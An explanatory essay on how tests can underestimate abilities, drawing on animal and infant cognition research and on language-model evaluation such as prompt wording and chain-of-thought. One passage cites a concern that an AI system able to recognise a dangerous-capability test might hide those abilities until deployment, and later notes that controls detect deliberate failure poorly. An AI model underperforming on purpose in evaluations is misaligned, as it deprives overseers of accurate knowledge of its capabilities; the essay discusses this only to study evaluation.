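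Small samples remain common. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) list Asian elephants among the species with evidence of self-recognition, and add evidence from a group of four belugas. They marked two of the four, and one of those two passed one test in a series.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested elephants without a mirror. An elephant stood on a mat, picked up a stick tied to the mat by a rope, and tried to pass the stick to an experimenter, which she could do only after stepping off the mat. Elephants stepped off significantly more often when they needed to than in control trials when they didn't. This is good evidence that they know their own bodies can get in the way. But an elephant could know that without recognising her face, so we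 cannot conclude from this result whether the elephants that failed the mark test should have passed it.

### Elephants and tools

Elephants swat flies with branches, but researchers had found little sign that they would use a stick to solve a new problem. In a study published in 2011, Preston Foerder and his colleagues hung food out of reach above three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and gave them sticks. None of the elephants used a stick to reach the food.

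The researchers also provided a large plastic cube. Without a period of trial and error first, Kandula, a seven-year-old male, moved the cube under the food, stood on it with his front feet and reached up. In later tests he fetched the cube from different places, used other objects when it was missing, and stacked smaller objects to try to gain height.

Foerder and his colleagues suggested that sticks had been the wrong tool to offer elephants. An elephant smells and feels for food with the same trunk tip it uses to grip, so holding a stick interferes with finding the food. Asterisk recounts that gibbons ignored tools on the ground but readily used them when experimenters hung them from a branch, because gibbons' hands are good for swinging through trees but poor at picking things up from a flat surface.

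Kandula's success shows that at least one elephant could use an object to reach food. It is less certain that he did it by insight, as the report argued. In 1984 Robert Epstein and his colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the experimenters hung the banana out of reach and left the box elsewhere, the pigeons pushed the box under it and climbed up. A young zoo elephant has many chances to learn to push things and stand on them, so Kandula may likewise have combined two behaviours he had already learned.

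The explanation about the trunk also needs its own test. A cube is bigger and more stable than a stick, and standing on something to reach higher may come more naturally to an elephant than knocking food down. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving elephants sticks in a task where they do not need to smell or feel for the target.

### Chimpanzees and what others can see

In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published a long series of experiments on what young chimpanzees know about seeing. The half dozen or so chimpanzees had learned to beg for food by reaching out to a person. They then had to choose which of two people to beg from, when only one of the two could see them. In one version, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside her head. In another, one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth.

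The chimpanzees begged from the two people about equally in most of these versions. They did well from the start when one person faced them and the other turned her back, but they may simply have preferred fronts to backs. Povinelli and Eddy saw little evidence that the chimpanzees understood seeing as a connection between a person's mind and the world.

Brian Hare and his colleagues thought it was odd to test chimpanzees by having them choose which of two helpful individuals to ask for food. Chimpanzees rarely face that choice, but they often compete for food, and the dominant animal usually wins. In experiments published in 2000, Hare's team put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece. A barrier hid the other from the dominant but not from the subordinate. The experimenters gave the subordinate a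 short head start, so it had to choose before seeing where its rival was going.

The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. They showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent and did not block the dominant's view, so they were not simply choosing food beside a barrier because it felt safer to eat there.

Replications have given mixed results. In 2002 Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the experiment and did not find that subordinates preferred food that their rivals could not see. In 2007 Juliane Bräuer and her colleagues did find the preference, and concluded that the distance between the two pieces of food was crucial because it affected how strongly the animals had to compete. If they are right, even the improved test can fail to detect the ability when its layout is slightly wrong.

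Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised a deeper objection in 2003. A subordinate that has lost many fights over food may have learned to avoid any piece that a dominant animal has been facing with nothing in the way. It would then make the same choices as a chimpanzee that understands what its rival sees. More experiments of the same kind cannot easily settle this, because any cue a chimpanzee could use to work out that another sees something is also one from which it could learn a rule.

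Even on this sceptical view, the begging experiments failed to detect chimpanzees' ability to use another animal's line of sight. Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees begged from people with buckets over their heads, but when Hare's chimpanzees competed for food, subordinates took account of a barrier between a rival's eyes and the food. This does not establish that chimpanzees think about what others see.

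### Infants and hidden objects

Piaget based his account of object permanence largely on watching his own three children. He found that a baby reaching for a toy stops as soon as a cloth covers it, as though the toy no longer existed. According to *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review comparing young crows and their relatives with other species, children usually begin to find fully hidden objects at about 8 to 12 months.

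To search for a toy under a cloth, a baby has to plan two movements, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy. A baby who knows where the toy is might still be unable to do this. In the 1980s Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues therefore used a test that required no reaching, in which they measured how long babies looked at an event.

In their best-known experiment, a baby watched a screen that lay flat on a table swing up and over like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees. The experimenter repeated this until the baby lost interest, then placed a box in the screen's path. The rising screen hid the box. In the possible event, the screen stopped on reaching the box, after about 112 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished.

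Babies usually look longer at something new, but these babies looked longer at the screen's full swing, which they had already seen many times, than at the shorter swing, which was new to them. When no box was in the way, they showed no such preference. Baillargeon first reported the effect in 1985, with Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, in five-month-olds, and then in 1987 in babies of four and a half months and some of only three and a half months. She concluded that they knew the box was still there.

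Marshall Haith attacked this kind of conclusion in *Who put the cog in infant cognition?* (1998). He argued that researchers were using looking time, a method for studying perception, to credit babies with beliefs and reasoning. A baby may retain a fading sensory trace of the box for some seconds after the screen covers it. The full swing would then conflict with this trace and hold the baby's attention, even if the baby had no idea that hidden objects continue to exist. The experimenter knows that the event is impossible and can easily read that knowledge into the baby's stare, which is a version of the mistake James described.

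Later experiments left both sides with results to explain. Susan Rivera and her colleagues reported in 1999 that babies who had not watched the screen beforehand looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible, perhaps because it contained more movement. This weakens the drawbridge experiment in particular. Yuko Munakata and her colleagues had tested Piaget's side of the argument in 1997 by teaching seven-month-olds to pull a towel to get a distant toy resting on it. The babies did this more often when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one. Both conditions required the same movement, so difficulty with reaching and pulling could not explain the difference.

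Munakata's explanation was that a baby's memory of a hidden object grows stronger with age. A weak memory may be enough to affect where a baby looks but not to guide an action. On this view, a five-month-old's object permanence is a matter of degree, and the two kinds of test disagree because they require different amounts of it. Kundey, Taglang and colleagues (2010) note that adult primates, like infants, seem to grasp certain principles about objects in looking experiments but often fail to search in accordance with them.

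### One task for four species

A researcher can give every species the same test instead of adapting it to each one. In *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species*, Mustafar, Harvey and colleagues (2018) did this with five humans, two monkeys, four rats and six tree shrews, small mammals fairly closely related to primates.

The animals faced three holes in a row with a light behind each. One light flickered 15 times a second and the other two were steady. An animal earned food by putting its nose or hand into the hole with the flickering light. At first the steady lights were only an eighth as bright as the flickering one, so an animal could succeed by choosing the brightest. The researchers then brightened the steady lights in stages until all three had the same intensity and only the flicker distinguished them.

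At the easiest level, the rats learned more slowly than the other animals, but their best scores were not significantly lower. At the hardest level, they largely failed. In their first three sessions with equally bright lights, the four rats averaged between 29% and 36%, when guessing would give 33%. The monkeys and tree shrews averaged between 48% and 72%. The rats had more practice than the tree shrews, completing about 7,100 trials each over the whole experiment, compared with about 2,800.

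Earlier research had shown that rats can detect a 15-hertz flicker, so Mustafar and colleagues looked for other explanations. The rats avoided the middle hole, more strongly as the task became harder. Rats prefer to stay close to walls, and the researchers grant that a row of holes may have put them at an unfair disadvantage. They suggest that rats might do better if the holes were arranged one above another or in a circular chamber.

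A dislike of the middle hole cannot explain the whole failure. A rat that saw the flicker perfectly but never entered the middle hole would still be right whenever the target was on the left or right, which is two thirds of the time. The rats were right only about a third of the time, which is what guessing would produce whichever holes they used. They seem to have stopped using the lights at all. They had little reason to start again, because guessing still earned them food, much as a rat in the discrimination box could eat regularly without looking at the windows. The rats were only slightly hungry, and Mustafar and colleagues think the food they got by guessing may have been enough to satisfy them.

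Mustafar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that their findings show the limits of rats and mice as models for human decisions based on sight. Later they restrict their conclusions about performance to this task, and allow that rats might equal or outdo the other species on a different one. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows clearly that rats tackled the problem differently from monkeys but is much weaker evidence about how well rats can use their eyes.

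### Whether an identical test is a fair one

A test is identical for two species if the apparatus and procedure are the same, and fair if its auxiliary demands are equally easy for both. A mathematics exam in French, for example, is identical for French and English pupils but does not compare their mathematics fairly. The row of holes brought out the rats' habit of staying near walls, but it made little difference to the tree shrews, which at first used all three holes equally.

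It is also hard to give every species an identical test. In Mustafar and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys sat in a chair and answered by hand, the rats and tree shrews walked about a box and answered with their noses, and the humans pressed keys. The monkeys received more food for each correct answer because they were heavier, and the rats had an extra stage of training because they had fallen behind. These adjustments were sensible, and they show that researchers who aim for an identical test still have to decide what would be fair.

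Adapting the test to each species means the scores are no longer directly comparable. If rats scored 80% with a column of holes and monkeys scored 80% with a row, nobody could be sure that the two species were equally good at detecting flicker. In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a way around this, which he called control by systematic variation. The researcher tests each species at many levels of hunger and reward, rather than trying to make hunger or reward equal for a fish and a rat. If the fish fails at every level, hunger and reward are unlikely to be the reason.

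The method works only for the factors a researcher thinks of varying. Euan Macphail, a British psychologist, argued in the 1980s that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, because some feature of the test might always explain why one species did worse. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes findings that challenge this view. In one task, the experimenter hides a reward under one of two cups and swaps the cups. Dogs, cats, pigs, goats, dolphins and bears have all either failed or possibly succeeded by simpler means, and only parrots and primates have conclusively passed. The tests may have been unsuitable for all those different mammals, but that would be surprising.

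### What a change of test can establish

Failing a test does not prove inability if the subject later passes a new test that measures the same ability and offers no easier way to pass. Most objections to the five cases concern whether the new test meets these conditions. A dog may watch a box instead of inferring where the food went, and a baby may stare at a large movement. In each case, a researcher has to remove the easier route and test again.

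A pass also doesn't show which change made the difference. Gagnon and Dore could estimate the effect of the moving container because the same dogs took all four versions of their test. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the elephant mirror tests. A single animal's success shows what is possible for its species but not how common it is, so we can't tell from Kandula how many elephants would think of moving a cube.

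Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often a failure comes from the test, because researchers are more likely to publish and retell a result when a new test reveals an unexpected ability. Asterisk remarks that few people would share a video of a salmon failing the mirror test. Few people outside the field have heard that rats still seemed colour-blind on Lashley's new stand. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to count all the redesigned tests, including those in which the animals failed again.

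## Why an able subject fails, and what a failure proves

Dogs lost track of a toy because they followed the container, and babies who could not lift a cloth seemed to forget what was under it. An able animal, person or AI system can fail in many other ways.

- It may be unable to perceive the stimulus. A colour-blind child will do badly at sorting red and green blocks, however well she understands sorting.
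- It may be unable to make the response. A man who has lost his speech after a stroke can't name a picture aloud, though he may recognise it at once.
- The task or the reward may not interest it, as when an elephant used to being muddy ignores a mark on her head.
- It may misread the task. A child who hears the same question twice may take this as a hint that her first answer was wrong, and change it.
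- The comparison group may have had practice that the subject lacked.
- It may run out of time or memory. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.
- Another process may interfere. A bilingual child can stumble in a vocabulary test because the word comes to him in his other language.
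- The tester may sample too few attempts. A darts player who hits the bullseye once in twenty throws will probably miss with his first three.
- The tester may mark a correct answer wrong, for example by rejecting "one half" because the answer sheet gives 0.5.
- It may hold back. A conscript who hopes to be sent home can misread an eye chart on purpose.

*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes a concern among safety testers that an AI system able to recognise a test for dangerous abilities might hide those abilities until it was deployed.

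Interference also occurs in AI systems, where researchers have watched it happen. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and his colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network could contain a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way. Its score improved once further training had removed those answers. Unlike anyone studying Lashley's rats, the researchers could find the method inside the network before its score improved.

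The remedy depends on why the subject fails. More throws will eventually reveal the darts player's skill, but the colour-blind child will keep failing until somebody gives her blocks in colours she can tell apart.

### Why testers stop looking

Testers are most likely to stop testing when a failure agrees with what they already believed. Macphail (1987) set out his doubts about differences in intelligence between species in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. In a reply printed with the article, the psychologist Edmund Fantino pointed to experiments on producing random sequences. As of 1985, the results suggested that pigeons could learn to do this and people could not. Fantino did not think anyone would conclude that pigeons were the better problem-solvers. Researchers ran more careful experiments, and with suitable training people learned to behave randomly too. Fantino suggested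 that if the pigeons had failed instead, researchers might not have investigated further.

James Kalat, another of the psychologists who replied, thought that comparisons of animal intelligence had fallen into obscurity partly because everyone seemed to agree on the results in advance. It hardly seemed worth much effort to show that a monkey is smarter than a frog.

Researchers' concern for their reputations can also affect what they look for. Asterisk recounts that Western naturalists once thought it bad practice to name the primates they were studying, and that many critics called Jane Goodall sentimental after she reported chimpanzees using sticks to fish for termites in 1960. In the laboratory, the behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without reference to thoughts or feelings, mostly watched rats press levers, and a researcher who records only lever presses will not discover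 that an animal can do something more complicated.

Asterisk reports that some sceptics refuse on principle to look at anything written by a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting how it will continue. Noam Chomsky made a milder version of this mistake in a newspaper article about ChatGPT. He wrote that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to people, a claim he could have checked in a minute. Readers tried the sentence and found that ChatGPT understood it correctly.

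### What one failure is worth

How much a failure should change a tester's mind depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that a subject with the ability passes. Suppose that 200 animals take a test, that 100 of them have the ability, and that an animal without it passes by luck 5% of the time. A tester who picks an animal at random starts with even odds that it has the ability.

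Suppose 100 able animals and 100 others take a test, and 95 of the others fail. If the test is a poor one that able animals pass only 30% of the time, 70 of them fail too. A failure then lowers the chance that an animal is able only from 50% to 42% (70 of 165). If able animals pass 95% of the time, only 5 of them fail, and a failure lowers that chance to 5%.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which for a failure gives

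$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{able})\,(1-s)}{P(\text{able})\,(1-s) + P(\text{unable})\,(1-f)}$$

where *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is the chance that a subject without the ability passes.

What a researcher believed beforehand also matters. A researcher who was 90% sure that the animal was able would still be 87% sure after it failed the poor test, and one who began at 10% would end at 8%, so they would disagree almost as much as before. A failure on the good test would lower the first researcher's confidence to 32%.

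More failures strengthen the evidence of inability if they are independent. Five independent failures on the poor test reduce the chance of ability from 50% to about 18%, and ten reduce it to just below the 5% reached after one failure on the good test. But suppose the five tests share a flaw, such as a picture hung too high for the animal to see, so that any animal that fails once will fail every time. The last four failures then add no information, and the chance stays at 42%, where it was after the first. Many failures in one kind of apparatus may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than a single failure.

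Testers rarely know the sensitivity of their test. They can usually work out how often a guesser would pass, such as 50% of the time with two cards, but they can't calculate what proportion of able rats would choose the right card. A tester who treats a failure as decisive is in effect assuming that the test's sensitivity is close to 95%.

The same arithmetic rules out a double standard in which a pass never counts in favour of an ability but a failure always counts against it. Some scientists worry that people are too ready to see minds in machines. Rushing sums up their advice as the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is some theoretical reason to expect the ability. He then considers a simple reading of this rule, which would impose that double standard.

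The example of the 200 animals shows why that view is inconsistent. Half of the animals are able, so if fewer than half of those that fail are able, more than half of those that pass must be. On the poor test, 30 of the 35 animals that pass are able, or 86%. Anyone who lowers their estimate after a failure must therefore raise it after a pass. Passes are weak evidence only if subjects without the ability also pass often, which testers can investigate.

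Rushing goes further and recommends abandoning the rule. He argues that, once made precise, it absurdly implies that failing a task would be evidence for the feature that theorists consider necessary for the ability.

### Repeated attempts

So far a subject has either passed or failed, but many subjects succeed only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

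$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A subject that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 95% chance in 300. A tester who stops after 10 will usually report that the subject cannot do the task.

Whether a 1% success rate counts as an ability depends on the use. Nobody would hire a surgeon with that record, but a burglar who can open one lock in a hundred can try every door in the street and needs only one to open. A computer program that can easily make thousands of attempts is more like the burglar, at least when it is easy to tell which attempts worked. Reports should therefore give both the success rate and the number of attempts.

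A single success should count as a pass only when luck is unlikely to produce one. A rat that jumps at random between two cards will almost certainly choose correctly at least once in ten jumps, so the tester has to compare a rat's total score with the score expected from guessing.

A tester who has seen nothing but failures can still put an upper limit on the success rate. After *n* failures in a row, the true rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from asking how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of *n* straight failures:

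$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, so for small *p*, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. After 10 failures it is 30% by this approximation, or 26% by exact calculation, so ten failures are compatible with a subject that succeeds a quarter of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of an animal that learns, gets tired or gives up during the test. The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. A thousand failures with the picture too high on the wall show that the rat almost never succeeds with the picture there, but they don't limit how often it would succeed if the experimenter projected the picture on the floor.

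### Bitterman's goldfish and Macphail's pigeons

As Macphail describes it, Bitterman's systematic variation extends beyond hunger and reward to other contextual variables (Bitterman's term), such as eyesight and dexterity. The researcher has to rule these out one by one until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left.

In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed until they ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16, as if they were disappointed. In 1967 Bitterman and a colleague tried something similar with goldfish, which swam for 40 worms and then for 4. Fish that had always received 4 worms swam more slowly than fish that received 40, so the size of the reward affected their speed. But the fish whose reward had fallen did not slow down at all. Bitterman suggested that goldfish, unlike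 rats, do not form expectations.

Macphail replied that rats do not always slow down either. Rats switched from a strong sugar solution to a weak one in a runway did not run slower than the comparison group, though the effect appeared when researchers measured drinking or lever-pressing instead. Very young rats showed it clearly with milk but only marginally with pellets. If the food or the measurement could hide the effect in animals known to be capable of it, perhaps the same was true of goldfish. Bitterman had also undermined his own explanation by finding that goldfish could learn to associate a colour with a line when the two appeared together.

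In his published reply, Bitterman said that he and others had given goldfish pellets, live worms and liquid foods, and had measured how quickly the fish set off, swam, entered the goal, struck a target and fed. He called the two papers that reported the effect in goldfish "patently deficient". Toads and painted turtles, like goldfish, had not shown the effect, but monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial had. He thought the mechanism behind it had probably evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals.

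Bitterman has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether goldfish show the effect. He failed to find it in experiments with different foods and different measurements, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the failures, and it would be a strange coincidence if unfavorable test conditions happened to match how the species are related. He was more cautious about intellect and granted that whatever goldfish lack might have nothing to do with learning.

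In a radial maze, food lies at the ends of several arms that spread out from a centre, and an efficient animal remembers which arms it has already emptied. In 1981 Alan Bond and his colleagues reported that pigeons did worse than rats in such a maze, and concluded that pigeons were worse at remembering places they had visited. Macphail wrote that he suspected the test was at fault. In 1985 two other researchers changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as Bond's rats, which supported Macphail's suspicion.

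Macphail called these alterations "relatively minor". In another reply, Timothy Johnston pointed out that they included coloured cards to help the birds find their way and up to 200 trials of graduated training, neither of which rats need. He preferred a 1986 experiment by Marcia Spetch and Charles Edwards, who put the food on widely spaced perches. Pigeons normally fly between feeding places, and here they matched the rats without special training. Johnston argued that asking whether pigeons have spatial memory is meaningless unless one also specifies the environment.

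The experiment with perches is stronger evidence, because the 200 trials of training in the other experiment might have taught the pigeons a new skill. But both support Macphail's suspicion that pigeons are more able than their results in Bond's maze suggested.

### Which side has to prove its case

Macphail concluded from cases like these that researchers should adopt the null hypothesis that all non-human vertebrates have the same intellect, and keep it until the evidence rejects it. He attributed people's advantage over other vertebrates to an inborn capacity for language. He also conceded that there was "far too little evidence" to adopt the hypothesis with confidence.

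Several people who replied to Macphail argued that he had treated a shortage of evidence as a finding. Andreas Elepfandt wrote that if the tests have been too poor to reveal differences between species, they have also been too poor to test the claim that there are none. Researchers had rigorously tested fewer than 1% of vertebrate species. The physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that Macphail must mean that differences had not been demonstrated, which is different from saying that they do not exist.

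Kalat asked why Macphail's assumption should stand until somebody refutes it. One could equally assume that frogs lack some complex skill until somebody shows that they have it. Macphail himself reasoned this way about language, assuming that other animals were incapable of acquiring it until somebody proved otherwise. Mauricio Papini added that Macphail's hypothesis seems to conflict with Morgan's canon, since it credits fish with problem-solving abilities for which there is no evidence.

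These objections are right that neither assumption should be the default. Researchers should start from even odds, or some other honest estimate, rather than certainty on either side, and then adjust it according to how good the tests were. Macphail was still a useful critic because he insisted that nobody should accept a difference on the basis of a single failure, and the pigeon results support him.

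### Human beings as the standard

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people with AI systems should distinguish competence from performance, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The paper applies this distinction to models that cannot answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities they assign to the possible answers may show that they have the ability being tested.

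People make errors too, and testers tend to forgive them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains how this bias might lead a critic to demand near-perfect scores before crediting a neural network with human-like command of grammar, while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. A fair tester would give people the same test to see how many errors they make, and would either allow for slips by both people and networks or count errors against both.

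Millière and Rathkopf complain of a similar asymmetry in research on language models. Researchers readily point out that a model may succeed without having the ability being tested, but rarely consider that it may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight", and suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism.

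Yair Lakretz and his colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences without any introduction. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the people had been trained too, so the second comparison is fairer.

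Another example is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and his colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.) The models matched or beat the average person on these and other analogy puzzles. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in it, and that language models count badly without a tool, such as one that runs code.

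Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, but a critic could reply that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure arises in a part of the system that does not contribute to its successes. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply, because someone must first identify those parts. An easier check would be to give the model a tool for counting and see whether its scores recover.

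Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for discounting a model's success because its method isn't human-like. They argue that a network can add if it uses a general method, however unfamiliar, but not if it looks up memorised sums. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. But they think human abilities should guide the search without becoming a requirement.

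In a 2025 comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz apply the lessons of animal research to both kinds of error. Their example of underestimation is arithmetic with large numbers, which language models often seem bad at. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. In a long sum, the tokens may not line up as the digits do on paper. Voudouris and colleagues report that dividing the numbers from right to left can greatly improve the answers, so at least some of the errors came from how the model received the question. They recommend varying the conditions systematically to find the causes of failures, which is essentially Bitterman's method.

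### The objection that there is always another test

Fantino called Macphail's hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle", because its defenders can always blame a failure on the test. Anyone could make the same excuse for any subject and any ability. They could claim, for example, that goldfish understand chess and fail only because the tests are unsuitable.

A single clear success would refute the claim that goldfish cannot play chess, but nobody can conclusively refute the claim that they can, because there will always be conditions that nobody has tried. Kalat thought Macphail had set his opponents this impossible task by asking them to show that a species could not do something under any circumstances.

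Craig Nagoshi described a related trap that he knew from research on intelligence in different human cultures. Before comparing two groups, researchers have to show that their test measures the same thing in both. But the most obvious sign of success is that the difference between the groups disappears. A researcher who relies on that sign will keep adjusting the test until the groups score equally, and then call it fair.

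A positive control checks that the test can detect the ability in subjects known to have it, which lets researchers measure the test's sensitivity instead of guessing it. Suppose that 20 subjects known to be able take the test and all of them pass. By the 3/*n* rule, the test probably misses no more than 15% of able subjects. If a new subject is as likely as not to be able before the test, and a subject without the ability has a 5% chance of passing by luck, then a new subject that fails has at most about a 14% chance of being able. If 60 controls take the test and all pass, the figure falls to 5%. A sceptic can still ask for another test, but has to explain why this one would miss the ability in the new subject when it detected it in every control.

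The controls have to face the same difficulties as the subject. The fact that sixty people can see the figures in a discrimination box does not show that the box would detect good eyesight in a rat. When no animal of the species is known to have the ability, a researcher can give the same animals an easier task that makes the same auxiliary demands. The laser dots on the wild baboons' arms and legs served this purpose. With an AI system, a tester could train one copy to have the ability and check whether the test detects it.

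Such a control rules out only the difficulties it shares with the real test. The baboons were interested in a dot on the leg, but they may not be as interested in one on the face. Controls are also poor at detecting deliberate failure, because a subject can pass the easy task and fail the hard one on purpose.

We can also ask people who blame the test to say what is wrong with it and what would happen if it were fixed. Macphail blamed the maze for the pigeons' poor scores on memory tests, and their scores rose when other researchers changed it. Defenders of the goldfish blamed the food and the way of measuring, but the fish mostly kept failing when researchers changed both. Each time a proposed repair makes no difference, a hidden ability becomes less probable, provided the repair really removed the suspected flaw.

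## Language models asked the same question in different ways

A researcher tests a language model by giving it a prompt and marking the text it returns. The model produces this text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one and adds it to the text. The researcher chooses the wording of the question, whether to put worked examples before it, and how the software picks tokens. At a "temperature" of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. At higher temperatures it draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones, so a model may be right on one run and wrong on the next.

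Answering a prompt leaves a language model unchanged, so unlike a rat, it does not carry habits from one test to the next. A tester can therefore ask the same model one question in fifty different wordings. Nobody made such a clean comparison in the mirror tests of elephants.

### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In 2020 Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, and found it good at simple factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. But it seemed unable to tell sense from nonsense, because it also gave straight answers to absurd questions, saying that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit.

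Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the problem was the prompt. GPT-3 continues a text, and a prompt has to establish what the AI in the conversation can and cannot do. He added an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then output "yo be real" in response to the question about bonks.

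A blog post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested whether GPT-3 could tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. It used about fifty questions, with thirteen worked examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Hardly anyone could answer five of the seven it wrongly rejected, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. GPT-3 rejected "How many eyes does a foot have?" but correctly said that a spider has eight, so it wasn't just reacting to particular words.

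Gwern Branwen, an essayist who experimented widely with GPT-3, concluded from cases like this that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In his view, one successful prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, and a failure may be the tester's fault.

The maxim is sound about failure but needs more care about success, because a model can hit on a right answer by luck if the tester samples often enough, and because the prompt can help the model reach it. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. The blogger noticed that both of the "how" questions among the worked examples were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer. The tally of 29 counts this as a success. A tester who knows the right answer can keep revising the prompt until the model gives it, but a person relying on GPT-3 to flag nonsense would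 not know which replies were wrong.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than detecting nonsense (Davis, 2022). He wrote a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know" as a reply to meaningful questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to the odd but meaningful question of whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

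Davis partly checked whether this prompt was also at fault, since its new option might have let GPT-3 avoid questions it could have answered. He put some of the questions to GPT-3 again with a prompt that lacked the option, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously answered "I don't know", so the option had not hidden correct answers in those cases.

Davis concluded that GPT-3 sorted questions better than chance but unreliably, and he stressed how small his sample was. The blog post supports much the same conclusion. GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones, which is much better than guessing. But it also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?", apparently because the worked examples of nonsense included a question about where rocks learn to play it. Lacker's test had missed an ability, but that ability was much less reliable than Cammarata's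 first results suggested.

### Writing out the steps

Larger improvements came in 2022, when researchers changed what the worked examples contained. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how Suzgun and colleagues chose 23 especially hard tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They left out any task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. When testers asked for the answers directly, GPT-3 and Google's large model PaLM did not beat that average.

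Suzgun's team then gave PaLM, without further training, worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. In a task called Web of Lies, the model has to work out whether someone is telling the truth from what several people say about each other. With examples that gave only the answers, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, which is the level of chance. With examples that included the reasoning, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest version to nearly 100% for the largest.

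Bigger models were better at the puzzle, but only when the prompt led them to write down the steps. Without such a prompt, scores stayed flat at 50%, which had made it look as if size would not help. Wei and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that prompting for steps helps most when a problem needs several steps, the model is large, and scores have barely risen with size.

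There is good evidence that the worked examples did not give the models a new ability to reason. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with invalid reasoning helped about as much as valid ones. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites Kojima and colleagues, who got models to reason with a short phrase and no examples. Neither kind of prompt could have taught a model the method for solving Web of Lies.

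Writing out the steps does, however, give the model more computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may really be unable to solve a long problem if it has to answer immediately. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Solving a problem this way still counts as an ability, since letting a model write before it answers is easy to arrange.

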